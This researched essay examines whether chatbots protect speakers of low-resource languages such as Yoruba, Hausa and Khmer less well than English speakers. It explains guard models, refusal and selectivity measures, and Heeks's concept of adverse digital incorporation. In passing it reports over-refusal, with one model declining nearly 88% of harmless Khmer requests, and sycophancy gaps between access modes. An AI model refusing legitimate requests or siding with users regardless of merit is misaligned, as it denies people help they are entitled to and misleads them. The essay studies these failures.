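# Safety of deployed language models in low-resource languages, and whether unequal protection amounts to adverse digital incorporation

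## What counts as a low-resource language, and what protects a chatbot's users?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers then train the model further to hold a conversation and to decline requests that could cause serious harm, such as a request for help with a poisoning. They also add filters and review procedures. People use chatbots in many languages, but safety research has centred on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much work on English as on Chinese, the next most studied language.

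A speaker of Hausa or Khmer may therefore be able to use a chatbot but have less protection while using it. Researchers can measure how large that difference is and in which systems it occurs, but whether it is also an injustice is a separate question. One form such an injustice could take is what Richard Heeks, a scholar of digital development, calls adverse digital incorporation. The term means inclusion in a digital system that lets a more-advantaged group extract disproportionate value from the work or resources of a less-advantaged one.

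### Languages with little digital text

"Low-resource" describes the data available in a language, not its speakers. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), defines low-resource languages as those with limited computer-readable data. Some have few speakers. Others have many speakers but little digitised text, and others have both but nobody with the means to do computational work on the language.

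Safety researchers usually want a number, and the usual one is a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It is a stand-in. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training text, so Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, sorted 23 languages by their share of the archive instead:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
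|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

Speaker numbers are a poor guide to these tiers. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) gives Swahili 98 million speakers, and Stanford HAI gives Vietnamese 97 million. Yet *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), following an earlier and widely used grouping, classes Vietnamese as high-resource and Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as low-resource. (Koyejo's own figure for Swahili is 200 million; the gap probably comes from how each source counts second-language speakers.) Hausa, spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, has about 58 million speakers according to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*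 (2026), far more than Dutch has. But W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026) lists it on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language the survey could identify.

The imbalance extends across Africa. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, examined FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. African languages account for less than 0.5% of it, compared with 13.3% for Russian alone. The 53 active Wikipedia editions in African languages together contain less than 5% of all Wikipedia articles, roughly the same share as the German edition.

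The tiers are coarse, and researchers disagree about where some languages belong. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) place both Swahili and Hausa in the low tier by Common Crawl share, but treat Swahili as a middle case because developers can find more curated datasets for it. The amount of available text also varies widely within the low tier. For Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, the largest available body of text is the Bible. Common Crawl is also a skewed sample of what people have written, and the organization acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content" (Common Crawl, 2024). A share below 0.1% means that a model has probably seen little of a language, but it does not establish how well any particular model handles it.

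### The layers around a model

Several mechanisms protect the user of a finished chatbot. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes writing usage policies, training and testing the model, enforcement while people use the product, and searching for new kinds of misuse. Five layers matter most for the user, and each can work better in one language than in another.

Safety training is the earliest protection. After a model has learned from its main training text, developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it tends to decline the harmful requests. Most of those examples are in English, so protection in Sinhala depends on how well the training carries over from English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that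 it often carries over badly. They attribute this partly to uneven coverage of languages in the main training text and partly to a shortage of preference judgements in people's own languages. In an audit of 20 datasets, Onuoha and colleagues found no natively written material on self-harm or sexual content in either Hausa or Swahili.

Developers could compensate by training and testing in more languages, but few had reported doing so by 2025. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose makers had published a system report. They counted 20 with wide multilingual support, but safety training and adversarial testing in multiple languages were reported for only five. Some developers may have done such work without describing it.

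A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a user's message, or the main model's reply before it is sent, and flags it as safe or unsafe. It can miss harmful content or flag innocent content, and a good score in English is little evidence of how often it makes either error in other languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which documents one such classifier, explains that training may never have covered the boundary between safe and unsafe content in those languages. Advertising a guard model as covering a language does not show that it works well in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that one guard model is advertised as covering 17 languages and another 119, with much of the non-English data machine-translated from English examples.

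Guard models perform poorly in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on prompts in ten African languages and scored them with F1, a measure that combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. About half of the prompts were harmful, so tossing a coin would score about 50%. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the others tended to flag harmless ones. Large commercial chat models did much better, which shows that the task is possible in these languages and that the weakness lies in the guard models.

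Filters in finished products can vary even among languages with plenty of text. *(S)elected Moderation*, an older audit by AI Forensics, found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked 90% of questions about European elections when they were asked in English, 72% in French and 28% in German. These figures don't show whether the cause was a weak classifier or a decision about where to switch it on.

Account monitoring tracks patterns over time. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes counting policy violations by users and customers, then taking automatic action or starting a review once the count passes a threshold. The count can include only violations that a classifier has caught. If the classifier misses most threats written in Hausa, an account that sends them will have few recorded violations, and nobody will suspend it.

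Human reviewers handle the cases that automated systems leave in doubt. They need to be able to read the message and know the place it comes from. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for a person of Asian descent who has adopted Western values. A reviewer working from a literal translation would miss the insult. A person or system must also identify a message's language before it can reach the right reviewer. In results that Azime and colleagues compiled for their readiness report, three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 identified East Asian languages more than 99% of the time, but none exceeded 80% on African languages.

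When other protections fail, users can still report harm through a button under an answer, a complaint form or a support address. For this to work, the user has to understand the form and its list of harms, and somebody at the company has to understand the complaint. A company may receive few complaints in Amharic because its product is safe in Amharic, or because Amharic speakers cannot use the form.

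### The product, the bare model and the downloaded weights

The number of these layers that apply depends on how a person reaches the model. A deployed product is a finished website or app that combines the model with the company's hidden instructions to it (the system prompt), filters, account rules and support staff. Software can also reach a model through a programming interface, or API, which takes in text and returns text without most of these additions. Some developers also publish open weights, the model's numerical parameters, for anyone to download and run on their own machines. The original developer's monitoring and review don't cover downloaded weights, so safety training is the only layer left unless the new operator adds others.

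Businesses that build chatbots on a model through an API also take on some of the responsibility for protecting users. Anthropic's guidance for these businesses makes it optional to pass along user identifiers, which help Anthropic trace a violation to a person, and suggests that they add safety filters and suspend repeat offenders. A small company's chatbot can therefore protect its users quite differently from the model developer's own chatbot, even when both run on the same model.

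Most safety studies test models through APIs or on downloaded weights, because researchers can send thousands of requests cheaply and repeat the test later. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, checked how far such results apply to chatbots. They sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but on a test of sycophancy (siding with the user regardless of the merits) one model's two scores were 28.4 points apart. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests barely narrowed the differences. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the chatbot always used the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from different model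 versions rather than from what the chatbot adds to the model.

That study did not measure refusals of harmful requests, but other work suggests that protection varies too. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between the web and API versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites evidence that the web interfaces of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated sensitive prompts more strongly than the APIs did. But the product is not safer in every respect. In *Not the Same Protector* (2026), four models gave medical directives in all 30 of their replies through both the API and the text interface, but less often through the voice interface, where one model's count fell to 10.

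A product's filter can narrow or widen the gap in protection between English and a low-resource language. A model that answers harmful requests in Khmer through an API may sit behind a filter in the product that blocks them. But the filter may also be weak in Khmer. An English speaker would then have two working layers of protection while a Khmer speaker has one or none, and the gap would be wider in the product than in the model alone. Tests of the model alone cannot show which is the case.

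### Four measures

In a typical test, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then sort the replies, often with another language model as the judge. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and researchers should report it separately for the two sets. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, and over-refusal means declining a harmless request.

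A model's refusal rate and unsafe rate may not add up to 100%, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof, declines 50, answers 30 harmfully and produces muddled text for the other 20. Its refusal rate is 50% and its unsafe rate is 30%. The muddled replies do no harm, but the model did not detect the danger in those requests, and a version with better Wolof might answer them.

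Selectivity puts harmful and harmless requests together:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

For the low-resource languages in the table above, Aziz and colleagues found that three small open-weight models declined an average of 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones. The difference between these rates, the selectivity, is 34.1 percentage points. A perfect model, which would decline every harmful request and no harmless one, would score 100.

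The refusal rate on harmful requests is not enough to measure protection, because a model that declines everything scores 100%. Someone who asks it in Yoruba how to store pesticide away from children gets no help, which is a failure of service and possibly of safety. Because the model also declines every harmless request, its selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0, the same as for a model that answers everything. In practice, one method that Aziz and colleagues tried for strengthening refusal led a Llama model to decline 87.2% of harmful requests in Khmer, about twice its original rate, but also 87.8% of harmless ones, so its selectivity was slightly below zero.

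Selectivity is also incomplete on its own, because models with very different refusal rates can have the same score. A model that declines 90% of harmful requests and 55.9% of harmless ones also scores 34.1, but it would give its users far fewer dangerous answers than the model in the example and no help with more than half of their ordinary questions. Both refusal rates need to be reported beside the difference.

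## What is adverse digital incorporation, and how does it differ from exclusion?

Refusal rates and selectivity can show that a chatbot protects Yoruba speakers less well than English speakers. Adverse digital incorporation requires that someone gain at Yoruba speakers' expense, which these measures cannot show. Heeks took the idea from research on long-term poverty, where some scholars thought people stayed poor because they had too little part in the wider economy, and others thought it was because they took part on bad terms.

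### Included and still poor

Development agencies, including the World Bank, long generally held that poor people lacked access to markets and paid work and would benefit from growth once they had it. Phillips (2011), in *Unfree labour and adverse incorporation in global production networks*, calls this the "residual" view and contrasts it with a "relational" view, in which the processes that bring growth can also make people poor because some participants have power over others.

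Heeks traces the relational idea partly to the economist Amartya Sen's phrase "unfavourable inclusion". Sen's *Social Exclusion* (2000) is mainly about exclusion and treats unfavourable inclusion largely as an aside. Sen advised researchers to keep studying the deprivations that unfavourable inclusion causes, but suggested that older methods might be better for analysing them.

*Forgotten by the highway*, by the South African researcher Andries du Toit, reports a survey of households in four poor neighbourhoods of Ceres, a centre of the country's fruit-export industry. These households had stayed poor while the district's economy grew fairly steadily. Because Ceres exports its fruit, a lack of connection to markets is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Du Toit argued that chronic poverty often comes from taking part in the economy on very disadvantageous terms, which researchers call adverse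 incorporation. He still used the concept of exclusion, and in *Adverse incorporation, social exclusion and chronic poverty*, Hickey and du Toit (2007) treat exclusion and adverse incorporation together and connect both to long histories of capitalism and state formation.

Phillips applied the idea to two extreme cases, what Brazilians call slave labour on cattle ranches in the eastern Amazon and child labour in Delhi's garment trade. The Brazilian records covered more than 21,000 workers, and in Delhi the researchers surveyed 220 households. Both industries supply international markets, and Phillips argues that the workers' bad terms were basic to how firms in those supply chains made money. She defines exploitation as the "substantial exclusion of the worker from the value produced by her labour", so a worker can be part of the economy and still get very little of what she produces. Poverty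 also forces people to take whatever work meets their immediate needs, and because that work leaves them nothing to save, they stay poor and have to keep taking it.

### Heeks's complaint about the digital divide

*From Digital Divide to Digital Justice in the Global South* (Heeks, 2021), a short conference paper, applied this argument to digital technology. *Digital inequality beyond the digital divide* (Heeks, 2022), a journal article, states the argument more fully and revises the model in ways that matter for chatbots.

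Both papers begin by criticizing research on the digital divide. In the mid-1990s that phrase meant a split between people who had computers or an Internet connection and people who did not. Researchers later broadened it to include differences in skill and use among people who were already online, and they looked at how gender, race, disability and income shape who gets online at all. Some renamed it "digital inequality". Heeks argues that the "foundational concept" is still exclusion from the benefits of technology, and quotes recent work that describes Africans as shut out of the Internet and four billion people as "digitally excluded".

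He objects that most people in the global South now have a mobile phone and Internet access, yet inequality persists. Farmers sell through online platforms and drivers find passengers through apps, and some of them lose out as a result. A theory of exclusion does little to explain their losses, because they are already using the technology.

Heeks, who introduced the concept of adverse digital incorporation, thinks the older research remains useful for the nearly three billion people who were still offline when he wrote, and for people who could not benefit from advanced applications, including artificial intelligence. So in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, he treated AI as a matter of exclusion. Much writing about AI and language still does. Stanford University (2025) introduced an interview with Koyejo, the computer scientist whose definition of low-resource languages appeared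 earlier, as a discussion of the risks of a "divide" and how developers can close it.

### The model

The extraction that defines adverse digital incorporation takes place inside a digital system. Heeks counts people and their tasks as part of that system, along with data and technology, so a chatbot system includes the company behind it, the workers who label its data and the people who type questions into it.

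The model covers the drivers that bring a group into such a system, the patterns in which value then moves unequally, and the causes that allow this. Heeks built it by collecting ideas from the poverty literature and matching them with digital cases, mostly from Africa and Asia.

The central pattern is exploitation, in which one group unfairly extracts value from another's efforts. Heeks gives the example of platform work in South Africa. Some workers who find jobs through apps there earn less than the minimum wage, and almost all earn less than a living wage, which is enough to cover basic needs.

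Commodification puts a price on something that nobody previously traded. Social media companies do this with users' thoughts, photographs and videos. The users supply the material for free, and the companies make money from it.

Cost-shifting, which Heeks added in 2022, is the pattern closest to chatbot safety. It distributes what he calls negative value unequally, so that the harms, risks and other costs of taking part in a system fall on particular disadvantaged groups and move away from others. On social media, for example, women suffer abuse and content moderators suffer trauma from looking at violent images all day. Heeks also borrows a case from the sociologist Kate Meagher, the Grameen "Phone Ladies" programme, in which poor women bought phone equipment on credit to sell calls to their neighbours. When too many sellers entered the market and returns fell, the women were left with the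 risk, while their customers could still make calls.

In criminal exploitation, criminals draw people into an online activity and illegally take their money. In the Wangiri scam, for example, a phone rings once and stops, and anyone who calls back reaches a premium-rate number. The scam has had victims in countries including Indonesia, Kenya and Pakistan.

Legibility gives a powerful outsider knowledge of people or resources, which the outsider uses to its own advantage. Some factory managers in China required workers to carry mobile phones, answer them outside working hours and accept that managers could read their messages. This gave the managers control over the workers' time, and one researcher called the phone a "wireless leash".

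Enclosure moves something a community held in common into a private or state-owned system. For example, a project with US government funding recorded what the Shuar, an indigenous people of Ecuador, knew about the medicinal uses of hundreds of local plants. The information went to the US National Cancer Institute, which put it into a closed database for large pharmaceutical companies. The 2021 paper lists enclosure as a separate pattern, while the 2022 article treats it as a possible result of legibility when the data concern local resources.

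Heeks gives three reasons why people join such systems: ignorance, compulsion and a lack of alternatives. The ignorance is often partial. Platform workers in Africa do receive an income, but many join without clearly understanding the risks. India's digital identity scheme, Aadhaar, is an example of compulsion. It began as voluntary, but people gradually came to need it to receive public services. Heeks thinks a lack of alternatives explains many of the economic cases. Migrants in South Africa told researchers that they joined platforms because the law, a lack of contacts or employers' prejudice kept them out of other work, so their exclusion from ordinary jobs led directly to their inclusion on bad terms.

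The causes are inequalities of power, and Heeks distinguishes four:

- **Design.** The advantaged group decides how the system works. In some projects that map poor neighbourhoods, outsiders collect the data and publish it online for other people's use. Other projects train residents to do the mapping and give them paper maps they can use themselves, so the extractive design was a choice.
- **Resources.** The Shuar did not know what their plants were worth to the drug industry, and had neither the money nor the equipment to turn them into medicines.
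- **Institutions.** Laws, standards and customs favour one side or fail to protect the other. Small East African firms that join global supply chains have to meet specifications written by the large companies that lead them.
- **Relations.** One side needs the other more. A ride-hailing platform can replace any driver, but a driver who borrowed money to buy a car may not be able to leave the platform.

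### Users and owners

According to Heeks, people often benefit from the digital systems that adversely incorporate them. Participants in China's Social Credit System could use some services without paying a deposit, and platform workers earn some income. He considers incorporation adverse when it produces "differential disadvantage", meaning that the advantaged group takes a disproportionate share of the value and the other group loses what it might otherwise have had. A chatbot that answers questions in Yoruba, even unsafely at times, may therefore be better than no chatbot and still incorporate its users adversely.

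Heeks does not specify how large a share is disproportionate, and the two papers differ slightly on the baseline. In 2021 he wrote that the disadvantaged group loses the value that "should" come to it, but in 2022 he used "could". The earlier wording requires a theory of fair shares, while the later one requires only a realistic alternative under which the group would do better, such as the mapping projects that residents run themselves. The later wording is easier to apply to chatbot safety because researchers can find out whether better protection was feasible. For example, Azime and colleagues tested guard models that were weak in African languages in which large commercial chat models had already done better.

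The concept also applies to groups, not whole systems. Heeks notes that most middle-class Indians are not adversely incorporated into Aadhaar, because they depend little on state services and have the money and contacts to get around problems. The same scheme can push the poorest further into poverty. Whether ChatGPT or Gemini is a case of adverse digital incorporation therefore depends on the group and how its members use the product. Even "Yoruba speakers" may be too broad a group, since a Lagos lawyer who gets a poor answer in Yoruba can try again in English, but many other speakers cannot.

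Digital-divide research mostly treats users as consumers who receive information and services, or fail to. Heeks also treats them as producers who contribute data, knowledge and labour, and he asks who captures the value of these contributions. For chatbots, this means asking what speakers of a language supply (text, conversations, annotation work) and who profits from it.

In Heeks's account of adverse digital incorporation, the two groups usually have different roles and are "not typically homologs". One may be a user and the other the owner, or one may provide data that the other uses. The flow of value between these roles produces the inequality. Studies of the digital divide instead compare two sets of actual or potential users, such as women and men or older and younger people.

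A safety gap between languages does not by itself establish adverse incorporation. Suppose a model declines 90% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Yoruba, and declines harmless requests equally often in both. This result compares English-speaking users with Yoruba-speaking users, the kind of comparison Heeks associates with digital-divide research. It is not evidence that English speakers took anything from Yoruba speakers. The developer, or a business that sells a service built on the model, is more likely to be in a position to extract value, and the measurement covers neither.

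Closing the gap would not rule out adverse digital incorporation either. Even if the developer raised the Yoruba refusal rate to 90%, it could still be taking Yoruba speakers' data and work for much less than they are worth. Heeks calls the fair alternative "neutral digital incorporation", in which value is spread evenly among everyone involved, and equal refusal rates fall well short of that.

Cost-shifting, however, somewhat blurs the line between the two comparisons. Heeks writes that the two groups *typically* differ in role, which allows exceptions. He also observes that men from an ethnic majority can enjoy a social network on which other users suffer harm, and that such a system can reinforce inequality between groups of its users. A gap in protection between English and Yoruba users looks much like this kind of inequality.

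To make the case through cost-shifting, a researcher would have to show that a company passed a cost on to its users, not just that costs fell unevenly. A company that launches in Yoruba without paying for safety tests in Yoruba shifts a cost to its Yoruba-speaking users, because it saves the price of the tests while they bear the resulting risk. If the company paid for the tests but tried and failed to fix the problems they revealed, those users would still face more danger than English speakers, but it would be harder to identify a cost that anybody passed on. Intent doesn't matter in either case, because Heeks's definition requires only that inclusion *enables* the extraction, so a company that never thought about Yoruba could still meet it.

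Heeks leaves open whether shifting burdens onto users, without extracting value from them, is enough to count as adverse digital incorporation. His definition mentions only the extraction of value. In his social media example, the two occur together because the platform makes money from users' contributions while some of those users suffer abuse. On a strict reading, a chatbot that exposed Yoruba speakers to more risk but took nothing from them would not qualify, though a looser reading would treat the money the company saved on testing as a kind of value gained at their expense.

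*Intersectional Data and the Social Cost of Digital Extraction* (2026) links profit and harm more firmly, though it is about data platforms in general. It argues that platforms profit from records of people's behaviour, while marginalised groups benefit less from the resulting services and bear a disproportionate share of the risks. It proposes a Pigouvian surcharge, a tax that makes a business pay for the harm it causes to others. Making the same argument about chatbots would require evidence that companies profit from a group's data, as well as evidence that the group bears more of the risk.

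### Other names for the same gap

Several neighbouring concepts could describe weaker protection in a low-resource language. They need different evidence, and most need less than Heeks's does.

Relative exclusion is the least demanding kind, because a group can have access to a system and still receive less of some benefit than others do. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a statistical model to separate the effect of language from income and population differences. It estimates that the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower in countries with low-resource languages than it would otherwise be. Protection is also a benefit, so a Yoruba speaker whose chatbot refuses harmful requests less reliably is relatively excluded from it. Heeks's own description of the digital divide covers people who are "absolutely or relatively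 excluded", so a defender of the older research could, without redefining any terms, argue that it already covers the chatbot case.

Quality-of-service harm, a term from research on algorithmic fairness, occurs when a system works less well for one social group than for another and people in the first group are worse off as a result. A standard example is a speech recogniser that misunderstands one accent more than others. The concept fits refusal tests well because it concerns performance across users and makes no claim about profit. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a taxonomy of such harms, covers extraction separately, listing labour exploitation and unethical data collection among "macro socio-economic harms", together with wider digital divides.

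Predatory inclusion is much closer to Heeks's concept of adverse digital incorporation. The sociologists Louise Seamster and Raphaël Charron-Chénier developed the term in work on student debt among Black Americans. *Targeted Ads and/as Racial Discrimination* (2021), which examined online advertisements for college scholarships in New York, describes it as the inclusion of marginalised people in extractive schemes. In its example, taken from the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, online colleges may target advertising at African American women and persuade them to take out loans with a higher risk of default. Some of these loans grow even while the borrower is repaying them. The students gain access to a degree, but the terms of that access harm them.

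Showing that a chatbot fits this pattern would require evidence that a company sought out speakers of a language, offered them a product on worse terms and made money from those terms. A company does not fit if it supports Yoruba only because its model happened to learn some, and its safety training happens to carry over badly. A company that advertised the product heavily in Nigeria while knowing that its safeguards failed there would fit better, but its profit would still have to come from the worse terms and not just from having more customers.

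Epistemic injustice concerns people's standing as knowers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker divides it into testimonial injustice, when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility, and hermeneutical injustice, when people cannot understand or explain an experience because the shared concepts they need are missing. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply both to language models. They argue that when a system handles a Swahili message worse than the same message in English, it in effect treats the Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable. Their example of hermeneutical injustice is a model whose training text contains no isiZulu words for dinosaurs or evolution, and which can therefore do little to support a discussion of science in that language.

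Hermeneutical injustice applies to safety more easily than testimonial injustice does. A complaint form may have no category for a threat that everyone in a town would recognise, so a user cannot report it in terms the company will understand. Testimonial injustice, as Fricker defines it, involves prejudice about who the speaker is, whereas a model trained on little Swahili may just be bad at Swahili. Khanna and Li answer that the shortage of text is itself a product of colonial history, so its effects are not innocent. That may well be right as history, but it still stretches the concept, since giving someone a low-quality answer and refusing to believe them are different wrongs.

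| Concept | Who is compared | What a researcher would need to show for Yoruba speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Relative exclusion | Users with other users | They receive less of a benefit, here protection, than other users of the product |
| Quality-of-service harm | Users with other users | Safeguards work less well in Yoruba, and people are worse off because of it |
| Predatory inclusion | Customers with a seller | A company offers them access on harmful terms and profits from those terms |
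| Epistemic injustice | Speakers with those who hear or interpret them | Prejudice lowers their credibility, or the system lacks concepts they need to explain a harm |
| Adverse digital incorporation | Usually users or workers with an owner | A more-advantaged group takes disproportionate value from their work or resources |

A single case can fit more than one row. A company might run weaker safeguards in Yoruba and also underpay the Yoruba speakers who label its data. The first would be a quality-of-service harm, and the second could be adverse incorporation. A researcher with evidence only of the weaker safeguards would be wrong to claim both.

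### Criticisms, and what Heeks can reply

Scholars have criticised the older idea of adverse incorporation more than Heeks's version, which seems to have drawn no full-length critique. Several of the earlier objections also apply to his version.

One objection is that a new concept was unnecessary. Nevile (2007), in *Amartya K. Sen and social exclusion*, answered du Toit by arguing that research on exclusion had already moved past a choice between included and excluded, and that Sen's framework could handle the complicated causes of chronic poverty. The same might be true of the digital divide, since Heeks describes how researchers extended it to skills, use and social background. He argues that they still framed the problem as exclusion, but his evidence is a reading of recent literature illustrated with three quotations, which shows that this frame was common but not that it was universal.

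Heeks's better reply is that the older research on skills and access can describe a ride-hailing driver's phone, education and app use, but cannot explain why he earns so little. That explanation must also include the platform that sets the terms of his work. The objection has more force for chatbot safety, because "relatively excluded from protection" describes a refusal gap quite accurately. Heeks's concept adds something only where there is also evidence about an owner.

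Du Toit supports the concept but concedes, in *‘Adverse Incorporation’ and Agrarian Policy in South Africa*, that writers had often used the term in a "theoretical and programmatic" way, to make fairly general points about poverty and how to think about it. Heeks built his model partly to fix this, by giving researchers a list of patterns, drivers and causes to look for. But he assembled the list from cases that already looked like adverse incorporation, so it has not been tested on many cases that might not fit. He acknowledges this by naming applying the model to new cases as the next step. Such a test is harder because "disproportionate" has a flexible meaning, and a determined researcher could probably find some disproportion in any system with an owner.

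Heeks raises two objections to his own work. The first is that it may not be specifically digital, and in the 2021 paper he asks whether his diagram is just a model of adverse incorporation in general. He tentatively answers that digital platforms concentrate powers that were once spread across a market, and that algorithms hide how a system makes decisions or shares out value. In the 2022 article he adds that users hand over data to owners who reveal little in return, and that network effects favour monopoly because a service becomes more useful as more people join it. Heeks thinks these features make extraction easier, but he does not argue that they cause it.

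He also worries that a theory based on power can make the less powerful look helpless. He points out that some people refuse to join digital systems, such as residents of informal settlements who keep their communities off digital maps and refugees who will not register with digital identity systems. Others join but get around the rules, as some Indians did when they used a relative's Aadhaar identity to complete a transaction.

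Mallett's (2026) *Afterlives of adverse incorporation*, a study of motorcycle-taxi riders in Kampala, Uganda's capital, gives the fullest account of such resistance. Ride-hailing platforms offered riders worse terms over time, until adverse incorporation was widespread. Many riders left the apps and went back to finding passengers without them, although that trade had become less stable. The study supports Heeks's concept but also shows why the terms of inclusion should not be treated as fixed. Inclusion that starts on decent terms can turn adverse later, so a verdict on a product at launch may not hold two years on. Riders could also see their earnings fall, whereas a chatbot user has no comparable way to notice that the safeguards in her language are weaker than those in English, which makes her less likely to leave for that reason.

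As of late 2026, nobody appears to have applied adverse digital incorporation to the safety of language models. Khanna and Li come close, describing a pattern in which institutions in the global North take language data from communities in the South, build models with it and sell the tools back to them. Like Heeks's account, this is an argument about extraction in which owners and data providers have different roles. Their study, however, compares how widely people speak each of 7,613 languages with how much of it exists online. These figures can show that a language is under-represented, but not who earned money from it or how safely a chatbot answers in it.

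## How far are speakers of low-resource languages included in conversational AI?

Heeks's concept applies only to people who take part in a digital system, and some writers doubt that speakers of low-resource languages do. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), an opinion article, argues that these speakers "have been unable to reap the rewards" of AI. Whether that is true depends on what counts as inclusion. A chatbot may accept messages in a language but answer them badly. It may also answer well in a language the company has never promised to support. A company may support a language that few people use with its chatbot.

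### Accepting a language and answering well in it

Accepting text in a language is a minimal form of inclusion, because a chatbot may accept a message without understanding it. According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for software developers, Claude can read and write "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". Unicode is the standard that gives every character in the world's main scripts its own number. Software that handles Unicode can take in Khmer or Amharic text even if nobody has prepared it for either language.

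Anthropic measures competence with exam questions. The test, called MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, which translators have put into other languages. Anthropic reports each result as a percentage of the same model's English score. Swahili and Yoruba are the two lowest-scoring languages in every version of its table:

| Version of the table | Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
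|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
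| November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| November 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The larger models improved by only a few points between the scores Anthropic gave in October 2025 and those in the mid-2026 version of its *Multilingual support*. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model, gained almost 14 points in Swahili. Part of that gain may come from extended thinking, a setting that lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. Haiku 4.5 was tested with this setting, which Haiku 3.5 did not have.

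Changes in how Anthropic ran the test could account for some of the much bigger rise by November 2026. It had switched to Global-MMLU, a different set of translations, and ran the models at their highest effort setting. It also left out questions that went unanswered or that its safety classifiers blocked, which made up at most 1.7% of the questions for any score. Even so, a model whose Yoruba score is 98.5% of its English score clearly reads Yoruba well, and no model in the October 2025 table reached 80%.

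The gap is still much wider in the small model. Fable 5.2 scores 1.5% lower in Yoruba than in English, while Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower. Small models cost less to run, so a start-up or charity building a cheap chatbot for Nigeria has a reason to choose one, and its Yoruba-speaking users would get the weaker performance.

Reporting a score as a percentage of the model's English score can also make a weak result look better than it is. If Haiku 3.5 answered 70% of the English questions correctly, its relative score of 46.1% in Yoruba would mean that it answered about 32% of the Yoruba questions correctly. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

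Translated exam questions test whether a model can understand formal text and choose an answer, but not whether it can write natural Yoruba or follow a message that omits tone marks and switches to English halfway through. Because the questions come from an American test, they also measure little of what a model knows about Nigerian law or the medicines a clinic in Ibadan stocks. A model that passes a chemistry exam in Yoruba may still fail to refuse a harmful request in the same language.

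Few languages have even this much evidence. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, including Hausa, Amharic and Sinhala, but Anthropic's table gives scores for only 15. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 61 languages, notes that developers often claim their new models support more and more languages, while the datasets for evaluating them remain limited.

### Official support

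A company officially supports a language when it commits to making its product work in that language, for example by translating the menus or recording voices. Companies tend to make these commitments for languages with large markets. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reports that OpenAI is building Hindi voices. Hindi is in the middle tier by share of Common Crawl, but India has more ChatGPT users than any other country.

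Companies are often vaguer about their support for smaller languages. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude as capable in many languages beyond those in its table, and advises developers to test any language they need. A business that launches a Khmer chatbot must therefore check for itself how good Claude's Khmer is. Even when a company officially supports a language, it has not necessarily committed to publishing safety results for that language.

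### Who uses chatbots, and in which language

The most direct evidence about use comes from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which classifies users by the language of the largest share of their messages. More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, none of which is low-resource. But among languages with at least a million active users in June 2026, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown fastest in their share of users since July 2023.

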